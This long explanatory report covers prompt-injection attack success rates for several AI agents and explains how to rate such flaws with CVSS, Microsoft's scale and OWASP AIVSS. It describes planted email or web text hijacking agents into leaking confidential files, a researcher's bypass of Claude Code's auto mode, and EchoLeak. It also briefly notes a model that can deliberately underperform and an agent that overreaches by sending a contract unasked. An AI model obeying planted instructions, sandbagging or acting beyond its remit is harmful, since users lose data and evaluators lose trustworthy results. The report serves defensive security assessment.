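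Anthropic tested Opus 5 with stronger safeguards, called auto mode. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the harness carries them out, so an attack has to get past both. The table gives results with extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Environments, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Environments, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
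| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5's lack of failures with auto mode is stronger evidence for auto mode than for Opus 5. Mythos 5 also had no failures with auto mode, although on its own it was nearly as easy to redirect as Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5.

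The two columns leave out some customers. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the July test, always uses probes, so nobody uses it in the unprotected form that produced the 31.5%. But customers can use it without auto mode, and the July results don't include that configuration. The closest published figure is Opus 4.8's 0.5% from May.

### Desktop results

Anthropic tests desktop use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in seven of the scenarios. Probes helped much less than in the browser. They reduced the success rate per attempt to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose to eight, because one attempt succeeded in a scenario where all 200 had failed without probes. Anthropic attributes that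 increase to chance.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of attempts without safeguards and 0.25% with probes. All the successes came from one scenario, which remained vulnerable with probes. Without safeguards, 15 attempts succeeded, about one in 13 of those made in that scenario. Because there were so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the share of scenarios in which an attacker could succeed within 200 attempts extends to about 34%.

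Anthropic correctly calls this a large improvement over Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 failed in 0.46% of attempts and in one scenario, almost the same as Opus 5, so comparing only the two latest versions could make a recovery look like a trend. With thinking switched off, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 both failed in 0.39% of attempts, but attacks succeeded in one scenario against Opus 5 and in three against Opus 4.7.

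### The newest models and other developers

Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary of its system card is more guarded, reporting that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test but is in one respect more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. The model also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

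The October results for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, show that a model can refuse more harmful requests than others yet be worse at ignoring planted instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, more than either Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. But it was less resistant than both on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, with most of its remaining weakness in graphical computer use. Against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments, it largely matched Anthropic's leading models.

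OpenAI reports a figure of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect injection. This is close to the 3.1% for a single attempt on the 28-scenario benchmark, but the two tests used different attacks, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Anthropic's July comparison does not include the newer GPT-6 Astra. A low rate for Astra would be harder to interpret because the model can deliberately underperform.

When the competition's organisers replayed the collected attacks, 45% succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. None of the attacks had been written for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, and this may explain some of the improvement. Meta's entry was SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The organisers group it with the open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), which they found generally less robust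 than Claude or GPT models. On the later benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark had an attack success rate of 16.5%, lower than any OpenAI model's but eight times that of Opus 5.

### Which results can be compared

The table below lists the main results. Claude models used extended thinking except in the competition. Where two figures appear together, the first is the share of attempts that succeeded and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

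| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5, about 12,000 attempts | 0.5%; 13 of 37 | Not tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Public competition, 37 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19,600 attempts | 8.5%; 37 of 37 | Not tested | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% at one attempt; 5.5% within 15 | Not tested | Opus 5; roughly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark |
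| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% at one attempt; 2.0% within 15 | Not tested | Opus 4.8; roughly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% at one attempt; 20.0% within 15 (public service, safeguards unknown) | See previous column | Muse Spark; roughly with the Claude models |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Muse Spark | 16.5% within 15 attempts (public service, safeguards unknown) | See previous column | GPT-5.6 Sol; roughly with the Claude models |
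| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | May safeguards: 0.5%; 5 of 129. Auto mode: 0.08%; 1 of 129 | Opus 5, using the auto-mode figure |
| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | Auto mode: 0%; 0 of 129 | Opus 4.8, using the auto-mode figure |
| Desktop, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | Probes: 5.11%; 8 of 14 | Opus 5 on the desktop |
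| Desktop, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | Probes: 0.25%; 1 of 14 | Opus 4.8 on the desktop |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | Probes: 2.09%; 15 of 40 | Opus 5 in coding |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | Probes: 0.18%; 4 of 40 | Opus 4.8 in coding |

Comparisons across tests can mislead even for a single model. Without safeguards on Opus 5, attacks succeeded in a larger share of attempts in the browser than in coding (3.70% against 0.56%), but in a smaller share of scenarios (9% against 33%). The coding attacker had 20 times as many attempts per scenario and used a different method of finding attacks.

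The mailbox agent could fall under either the browser or the desktop rows. If it reads mail through a browser extension with auto mode on, the closest result is the zero. If it uses a desktop mail program with only probes, the closest result is the one scenario in 14 where an attacker could still succeed.

### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser when auto mode is on, since no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's figures support him on the 28-scenario benchmark and on the desktop, but Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates without safeguards in the browser and in coding.

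Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that, again, no attacks succeeded, this time in 720 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee joked that the announcement's title should have claimed to defeat the lethal trifecta, the combination of features that Willison had warned about, and Willison wrote that he would love to believe it.

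The independent scenarios partly answer the objection that developers evaluate their own models, although Anthropic still chose and paid for the evaluation. They do not answer the objection that a fixed set of scenarios covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Within weeks, on 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a new attack against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the attack starts with a request to summarise a web page.

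Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of Rehberger's attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples are too small to establish a general success rate. The results are compatible with the 720 failures, because the 72 scenarios sampled one group of attacks and Rehberger looked for a single attack outside that group, which is all a real attacker needs. Rehberger's finding concerns a coding agent, so it does not disprove the browser result, but the product he attacked relied on the same kind of protection.

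Anthropic's earlier tests give another reason for caution, because their low attack success rates depended on the attacks available at the time. Opus 4.8's rate on the old browser test was close to zero until professional red teamers wrote new attacks. In coding tests, the standard version of Shade found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version on older models, and it successfully attacked Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. The same had happened to Opus 4.5 in desktop tests.

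The current browser attacks may have the same weakness. The red teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on later models. Opus 4.8's results without safeguards are identical in the May and July cards, which suggests that the attacks had not changed when Anthropic tested Opus 5. In the competition, attacks written for a weaker model often failed on a stronger one, so the test could understate what an attacker could do by working on Opus 5 directly. Anthropic had also run a one-week bug bounty for Opus 4.8, in which people competed to attack that model directly in 12 scenarios. It was still preparing the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

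Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the research he linked to concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Even if the reader is right, today's agents don't use such a model. Rehberger advises relying on operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic, neither of which depends on the model's judgement.

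"Nearly solved" fairly describes known attacks on a browser agent in auto mode. A supplier who copies an injection from the internet into an email would probably fail against Opus 5 with that protection. But a supplier who buys access to the same product and spends weeks practicing attacks on it is a stronger attacker than any in the July browser test.

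## Rating severity by impact and with CVSS

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attack succeeds, but not what the attacker gains. Suppose the assessor finds two planted sentences that work on the mailbox agent. The first makes the agent open its summary with the supplier's advertising slogan in 45 out of 50 runs. The second makes the agent send out the confidential contract in one out of 50 runs.

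The slogan attack has an ASR of 90% and the contract attack an ASR of 2%. But the slogan only irritates the user for a moment, while the company cannot get the contract back. A team that fixed flaws in order of ASR would fix the slogan flaw first, even though the contract flaw does more harm.

### What a severity rating measures

A severity rating is a number or label that shows how much harm a flaw could cause. The most widely used scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns and maintains CVSS.

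FIRST's rules for judging impact are useful with any scale. Assessors should consider a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the product, but count only a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. If the agent finds the contract and writes the message but runs out of steps before sending it, the assessor has not yet seen a leak. One completed leak is enough to show that an attacker can cause one, even if 49 other attempts failed.

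Assessors should also count only what the attacker gains from the exploit. If the emailed document is the supplier's own contract with the company, the supplier learns nothing because it already has a copy. Emailing the supplier a competitor's contract does serious harm.

A CVSS score leaves out much of what a company cares about. FIRST places the number of affected customers, the money lost and the public reaction outside CVSS. NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of software flaws, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS is not a measure of risk. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) makes the same point about the base score.

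### Microsoft's ratings for AI systems

The simplest published scale for prompt injection is based on what the attacker can do and whether a user has to take part. Microsoft uses it to sort reports from outside researchers.

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None (zero-click) | Critical |
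| The same | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Only influence or manipulate the model's output | Not specified | None listed |

Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, but it gives no rule for turning a success rate into a rating. It classifies reports of harmful content, such as hate speech, only as in scope or out of scope, without a severity rating. Microsoft rates extracting another user's confidential input as Important, but it does not count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability.

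Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced the classification, explains the reasoning behind the table. Being able to insert text into a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed what the model did. Microsoft also excluded cases that affected only the attacker, and gave a higher severity when other people saw the manipulated answer or when the answer influenced decisions about them. The current definition of prompt injection requires "a specific security impact".

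Under the current table, the supplier's slogan would get neither rating. Other changes to a summary are harder to rate. In the public competition's contract-deadline scenario, leaving the message out of the summary changes only the output, but marking it as read is an action in the user's account, and assessors could disagree about whether that action is "privileged".

The leaked contract clearly meets the first condition, so its rating depends on user interaction. In one version of the mailbox example, the agent checks for new mail every morning and summarizes it without being asked. When the supplier sends an email, the contract leaves the company without any user action, so the vulnerability is rated Critical.

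In the other version, the agent reads mail only when the user asks for a summary. If that request counts as user interaction, the flaw is rated Important. But the user has not clicked on anything the supplier sent, or even seen it, and Microsoft's table does not make clear whether an ordinary request to an assistant counts.

### The CVSS base metrics

CVSS requires more judgements and combines them with a formula. The base score uses eight metrics that describe the flaw itself and should stay the same over time and across companies. The table below uses version 3.1, which many published scores still follow.

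| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and constants | Mailbox example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away the attacker can exploit the flaw | Network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 | Disputed |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (the last two are higher if scope changes) | None |
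| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85; required 0.62 | Disputed |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula | Disputed |
| Confidentiality | How much private information the attacker obtains | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | The same constants | Low |
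| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the system working | The same constants | None |

The first four metrics measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure its impact. The attack vector is network because the supplier can send the email from anywhere. The supplier needs no account on the user's systems, so no privileges are required.

FIRST reserves a "high" confidentiality rating for a total loss of confidentiality, or for a partial loss in which the disclosed information has a direct, serious impact. Leaking a confidential contract that the attacker specifically asked for meets the second condition. If the planted text could only make the agent leak whatever happened to be on the screen, "low" would be more accurate, because the attacker would not control what leaked.

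The integrity impact is low because the agent sends a message that the user never approved, but the attacker changes little else. If the assessor showed that planted text could also make the agent overwrite or delete any file, the integrity and availability impacts would both be high, and the score for an easy attack would rise to at least 9.8. That is close to David C's upper bound, which assumes direct access to the agent's tools. Under FIRST's rule about confidence, an assessor can't claim 9.8 based only on one leaked contract.

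### Working out the score

The formula first combines the three impact values:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

If scope is unchanged, multiplying by 6.42 gives the impact part of the score:

6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217

Next comes exploitability, the product of the four ease-of-attack constants and 8.22. With low complexity and no user interaction, it is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

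The two parts add up to 8.104. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is **8.2**. With high complexity and required interaction, two constants change:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.620

The total is now 5.837, which rounds up to **5.9**.

If the harm counts as crossing into another system, the assessor uses a different impact formula, which gives 4.717 here, and multiplies the total by 1.08. The two scores become 9.3 and 6.9. The table below adds the intermediate combinations.

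| Attack complexity | User interaction | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 8.2 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Low | Required | 7.1 (High) | 8.2 (High) |
| High | None | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.5 (High) |
| High | Required | 5.9 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |

The words in brackets are FIRST's severity bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. All eight scores are for the same email and stolen contract, yet they span three bands.

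The formula contributes little to that spread. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the equation's results with the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. For the mailbox, the choice of metric values changes the score by up to 3.4 points. Readers therefore need to see the chosen values as well as the score, and FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, a short string of letters that records the value chosen for each metric.

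### Asking for a summary as user interaction

FIRST defines user interaction as a requirement that a person other than the attacker, or a process that person started, take part in the compromise. Read literally, this makes interaction "required" if the agent opens mail only when the user asks. If the agent reads mail on its own schedule, the value is "none".

The argument against the literal reading is that "required" makes the flaw look harder to exploit than it is. FIRST's example of required interaction is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only while an administrator is installing an application, which happens rarely. But a person who uses a mail assistant asks it about mail every day, so the supplier only has to wait for the next request.

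The literal reading is easier to apply consistently, and it gives the two versions of the mailbox agent different scores, 7.1 and 8.2, if complexity is low and scope is unchanged. An assessor who chooses it should add that the interaction is routine. Published scores do not always follow this reading, and those for a Copilot flaw, discussed below, are an example.

If the harness asks the user to approve every message to a new address before sending it, the attack needs a second human action, one much less routine than requesting a summary. CVSS version 3.1 has only one value for required user interaction, so a flaw that requires only a summary request gets the same score as one that also requires the user to approve a suspicious message.

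How the text arrives can also affect the attack vector. FIRST treats an attack as local when it relies on tricking someone into opening a malicious document. If the supplier's sentence is in a file that the user downloads and asks a desktop agent to open, an assessor could reasonably choose "local" for the attack vector and "required" for user interaction. With low complexity and unchanged scope, the score would fall from 7.1 to 6.1, even though the agent would leak the same contract.

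### An attack that works one time in fifty

Of the three disputed choices, complexity affects the score most. Changing it from low to high lowers the score for the easiest version of the mailbox attack from 8.2 to 6.5.

FIRST defines attack complexity as low when the attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is high when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so the attacker cannot succeed at will and must first invest a measurable amount of effort. An email that works once in 50 runs seems to fit the second description, because the attacker cannot control the randomness in the model's output and any single email will probably fail.

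But emails cost almost nothing. If each email independently had a 2% chance of causing a leak, 50 emails would give the supplier a 64% chance of at least one leak, and 150 would give about 95%. Whether sending 150 emails is a "measurable amount of effort" is debatable, and version 3.1 doesn't specify a success rate at which complexity changes from low to high.

The assessor should find out what produced the 2% ASR before rating attack complexity. It could come from sending the same email 50 times and succeeding once, or from sending 50 different emails, one of which worked and would work again nearly every time. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target's weaknesses well. That attacker would send only the email that works, so attack complexity is low in the second case. Rerunning each successful email 20 or 30 times is an easy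 way to tell the two cases apart.

The same assumption means that the skill needed to write the email does not count toward complexity. If the email works reliably, an assessor can reasonably rate the complexity as low, even if the attacker spent weeks practising on a private copy of the agent.

Optional safeguards do not raise complexity either. When an attack depends on a particular configuration, FIRST tells assessors to score the product as if it were configured that way. If the email works only when the customer has turned off an optional classifier, assessors calculate the base score as if the classifier were off.

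### The model, the harness or the mailbox

Under FIRST's test, Scope depends on whether the same security authority manages both the vulnerable component and the one that is harmed. A security authority is whatever defines and enforces access, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox.

The model is the component that wrongly treats the supplier's sentence as an instruction, but it enforces no access rules of its own and holds nothing the supplier wants. An assessor who names the model as the vulnerable component will therefore find all the harm outside it, and will tend to conclude that scope has changed.

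The harness is a better candidate for a security authority, because it applies permissions. If the vulnerable component is the whole agent (the model and its harness), the contract is in a file store that another application runs with its own access rules, which also points to changed scope. FIRST's exception for a component that serves only the vulnerable one, such as a database that a single application uses, doesn't apply here because people open this file store directly every day.

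The argument for rating scope as unchanged is that the agent signs in as the user and opens only what the user may open. The same account permissions apply throughout, so no one crosses a boundary that the file store enforces. This argument is strongest when one company supplies the assistant, the mail service and the file store as a single product.

For a separate agent that works in someone else's mail program, "changed" is the more natural choice because the supplier started with no access to the file store and obtained a document from it through a flaw in a different product. In the mailbox example, this choice adds 1.0 to 1.1 points, which raises the rating from High to Critical at the top of the range. The assessor should name the vulnerable component in the report, since the vector records that scope changed but not between which components.

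### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, splits or replaces each of the three disputed metrics.

User interaction now has three values: "None", "Passive" and "Active". "Passive" covers limited, involuntary contact with the attacker's content, such as visiting a page that someone has altered. "Active" covers deliberate steps, such as accepting a security warning or submitting a particular string to an application. Asking for a summary is therefore passive, while approving a suspicious outgoing message is active. Pasting the supplier's email into the request is probably active too.

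FIRST's definition of attack complexity now excludes the time and number of attempts an attacker needs. Complexity is high only when the attacker has to get around something built to improve security. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally in the way a system runs. It is "present" when, for instance, an attacker may have to launch the attack several times against one target. An email that works one time in fifty therefore has low complexity with attack requirements present. FIRST's published examples include a flaw that scored 7.0 with high complexity in version 3.1, and 7.3 with low complexity and attack requirements present in version 4.0.

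A classifier that comes with the product and blocks obvious injections would make attack complexity high, because an attacker who doesn't disguise the text will always fail. A mail filter that one company adds for itself belongs in that company's own adjustment of the score. The model's training against injection is harder to classify. It is a security measure, but plain injections sometimes get through it, and FIRST's definition of high complexity requires that an attack always fail unless the attacker acts to overcome the obstacle. The training therefore seems to fit better under attack requirements.

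Version 4.0 has no scope metric. The assessor instead rates the three kinds of impact twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other system affected. FIRST treats two components as one system when one of them works solely for the other, so the model and its harness count as one system. A mailbox or file store that people also use directly is a separate system.

| Feature of the attack | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
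|---|---|---|
| The agent reads mail on its own schedule | Interaction: none | Interaction: none |
| The user asks for a summary | Interaction: required or none, depending on the reading | Interaction: passive |
| The user must approve the outgoing message | Interaction: required | Interaction: active |
| The email works one time in fifty | Complexity: low or high, depending on the reading | Complexity: low; attack requirements: present |
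| The email must evade a built-in classifier | Complexity: usually high | Complexity: high |
| The contract is in a separate file store | Scope: changed or unchanged, depending on the reading | High confidentiality impact on another system |

For an agent that reads mail on request and leaks the contract one time in fifty, a defensible version 4.0 vector is:

AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:L/SA:N

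The values up to "UI:P" record how the attack works. The next three record a small loss of integrity in the agent, because the attacker changed what the agent did. The last three record the leaked contract and the message the user never approved.

A calculator scores this vector by looking up its severity group rather than applying a short formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity, had experts compare the groups, and used the results to rank them. After finding the vector's group, the calculator makes a small adjustment for the vector's position within it.

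This method weakens some of the new distinctions. Attack complexity and attack requirements share a category with only two levels, and a finding drops to the lower level when either metric is below its most severe value. An email attack that needs 50 tries gets the same level as one that needs 50 tries and must also evade a classifier, so only the small adjustment separates their scores. Passive and active user interaction also share a level when the attack works over the network and needs no privileges.

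The rating still depends on where the assessor draws the boundary between systems. If the assessor treats the agent and the file store as one product, the lost contract moves from the "other system" ratings to the "vulnerable system" ratings, and the finding falls into a different set. Version 4.0 does require the assessor to state where the harm occurred, which the single word "changed" does not show.

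### Adjusting a score for one company

A base score describes the product, and each company can adjust it for its own circumstances. In CVSS 3.1, the company rates how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and can replace any base value that does not apply to it.

The easiest version of the mailbox attack has a base score of 8.2. A law firm might rate its need for confidentiality as high, which would raise the score to 9.6. A company whose file store holds mostly published brochures might rate it as low, which would lower the score to 6.8. A company whose harness holds all messages to new addresses for approval can change user interaction to "required", which gives a score of 7.1. The developer cannot make these adjustments for its customers because it does not know what they keep in their files.

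### EchoLeak and its two scores

EchoLeak, a real flaw that resembles the mailbox example, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, chats and documents. An outsider could plant text that caused Copilot to disclose internal information. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and that no one had found evidence of real attacks. The researchers who disclosed it called this kind of flaw an "LLM scope violation".

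GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two CVSS version 3.1 scores for the flaw (CVE-2025-32711), one from Microsoft and one from the NVD.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, complexity, privileges, interaction | Network, low, none, none | The same |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
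| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Microsoft and the NVD agree on how easy the attack is and on the loss of confidentiality, but differ on integrity and scope. Changing only integrity in the NVD's version would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.2, and changing only scope would raise it to 8.6. Changing both gives Microsoft's score of 9.3. The top score for the mailbox example is also 9.3 because it has the same metric values.

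The database entry gives no reasons for either choice. The official description mentions only disclosure of information, which may explain why the NVD recorded no loss of integrity. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's behaviour as a small loss of integrity. It may also have treated Copilot and the data it reads as separate systems, even though it supplies both.

Other sites copy only one of the two scores, so readers could mistake one flaw for two. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows 9.3 and lists the version 4.0 score as awaiting analysis. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows 7.5.

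Both scores also treat the flaw as needing no user interaction, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) describes it as zero-click. Yet according to a social media post reproduced by Intruder, the hostile email stays unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. The post is weak evidence, but if it is right, Microsoft and the NVD did not count an everyday request to an assistant as interaction. An assessor who followed them would rate both versions of the mailbox agent as zero-click, and therefore as Critical on Microsoft's scale.

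Microsoft's own severity scale and CVSS can give the same flaw different ratings. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists CVE-2025-53787, a second Copilot flaw, as Critical on Microsoft's scale but 7.5, or High, in CVSS. Microsoft rates a flaw Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without interaction, while a flaw that affects only confidentiality and stays within one scope cannot score above 7.5 in CVSS.

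The same listing's vector records no loss of integrity, but the description below it records a low loss. The listing's adjusted score of 7.1, which takes into account that a fix exists and no attack code is public, is consistent only with the low loss. With no loss, it would be 6.5. The listing seems to combine two different assessments, which a reader could not have noticed from the 7.5 score alone.

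### Whether the scales separate one attack from another

A severity scale helps a team decide what to fix first only if it gives different scores to attacks that differ in severity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether four scales do this for attacks on language models. They used every scale to rate 56 published attacks, eight in each of seven groups, including prompt injection, two kinds of jailbreak and training-data poisoning.

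The four were CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The Risk Rating from OWASP, a software-security organisation, multiplies likelihood by impact, and its 15 factors include damage to a company's finances and reputation. With SSVC, the assessor follows a decision tree to one of four instructions, from "defer" to "immediate", rather than calculating a score.

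GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rated the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. They found that the ratings varied little between attacks, and concluded that many of the factors, especially those with a few fixed values, as in CVSS, suit these attacks poorly. Scales with more general factors distinguished the attacks better.

The eight white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, illustrate the problem. They all have the same attack vector, scope and impact values, and their CVSS scores range only from 6.9 to 8.5. Each has low confidentiality impact and high integrity impact, the reverse of the mailbox leak. CVSS weights the two kinds of impact equally, so making a model produce forbidden text counts as much as stealing a confidential contract.

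The study is weaker evidence about the scales than its conclusion implies. Attacks of one type should get similar scores if they do similar harm, so low variation within a group is not necessarily a fault. Averaging the three raters' scores also reduces variation. The raters made mistakes, too. Llama first marked user interaction as required because the attacker had to interact with the model, although the metric excludes the attacker's own interaction. GPT-4o gave two different attacks identical scores until the researchers asked it for distinct ones.

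Four of the 16 CVSS scores printed for jailbreaks also do not match the vectors beside them. One black-box jailbreak, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers, has a printed score of 5.4, but its vector gives 3.7. If the vectors are correct, the scores for black-box attacks vary more widely than printed, from 3.7 to 8.2 instead of from 5.4 to 8.2.

To check their method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine software flaws that human experts had already scored. The models' CVSS vectors matched the experts' in seven cases. Since those flaws date from 2014 to 2019, the models may have seen the official scores in training, which would make the check easier than scoring a new attack.

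More recent argument has focused on which findings CVSS should cover. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, separates AI security from AI safety. If a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot look up another customer's order, the result is an ordinary loss of confidentiality, which CVSS can score. If a chatbot produces hateful language on demand, no one has lost data or control of a system, and the harm depends on who sees the text. For safety findings like this one, Barlow recommends a severity table built around each organization's worst outcomes. Her employer, the bug-bounty company Intigriti, designs such tables for its clients, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. But Microsoft makes a similar division by leaving harmful content out of its severity ratings.

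On this division, the supplier's email is a security finding, and CVSS suits it. If the agent overreaches and sends a supplier the contract unasked, the loss of confidentiality is the same, and the CVSS impact metrics still describe it. But there is no attacker, so the exploitability metrics, such as attack vector, complexity and privileges, do not apply. An assessor can rate such a finding by its outcome, as Barlow suggests for safety findings, and list it separately from the scored vulnerabilities.

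No CVSS base metric measures how much an agent can do without supervision or how many tools it has. OWASP's draft AIVSS adds those factors to a CVSS score, so assessors still have to rate user interaction, attack complexity and scope first.

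## Scores that add the agent's autonomy and tools

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to how freely the agent acts, what tools it has and how much it remembers. One of the project's leaders announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The scale is still a draft. AppSec Adventures expected version 1.0 in 2026 (2025, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*), but the security vendor Spektion still gave the version as 0.8 in mid-2026.

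### How an agent can make a flaw worse

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more severe. Its example is an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The mailbox example supports this argument, since the supplier's sentence leads to a leak only because the agent can open the file store and send messages.

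However, CVSS version 4.0 already counts part of this difference. It rates harm to other systems separately, and OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents. Access to the file store therefore raises the AIVSS score twice, first through the base score and again as one of the agent's tools.

### The ten factors

The assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below shows one reasonable set of values for the mailbox agent.

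| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxed or non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can make changes, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud systems | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Accepts only structured inputs | Used for searches and questions | Drives planning and tool use | 1 |
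| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Complete record of its decisions | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
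| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited changes, for example for one tool | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

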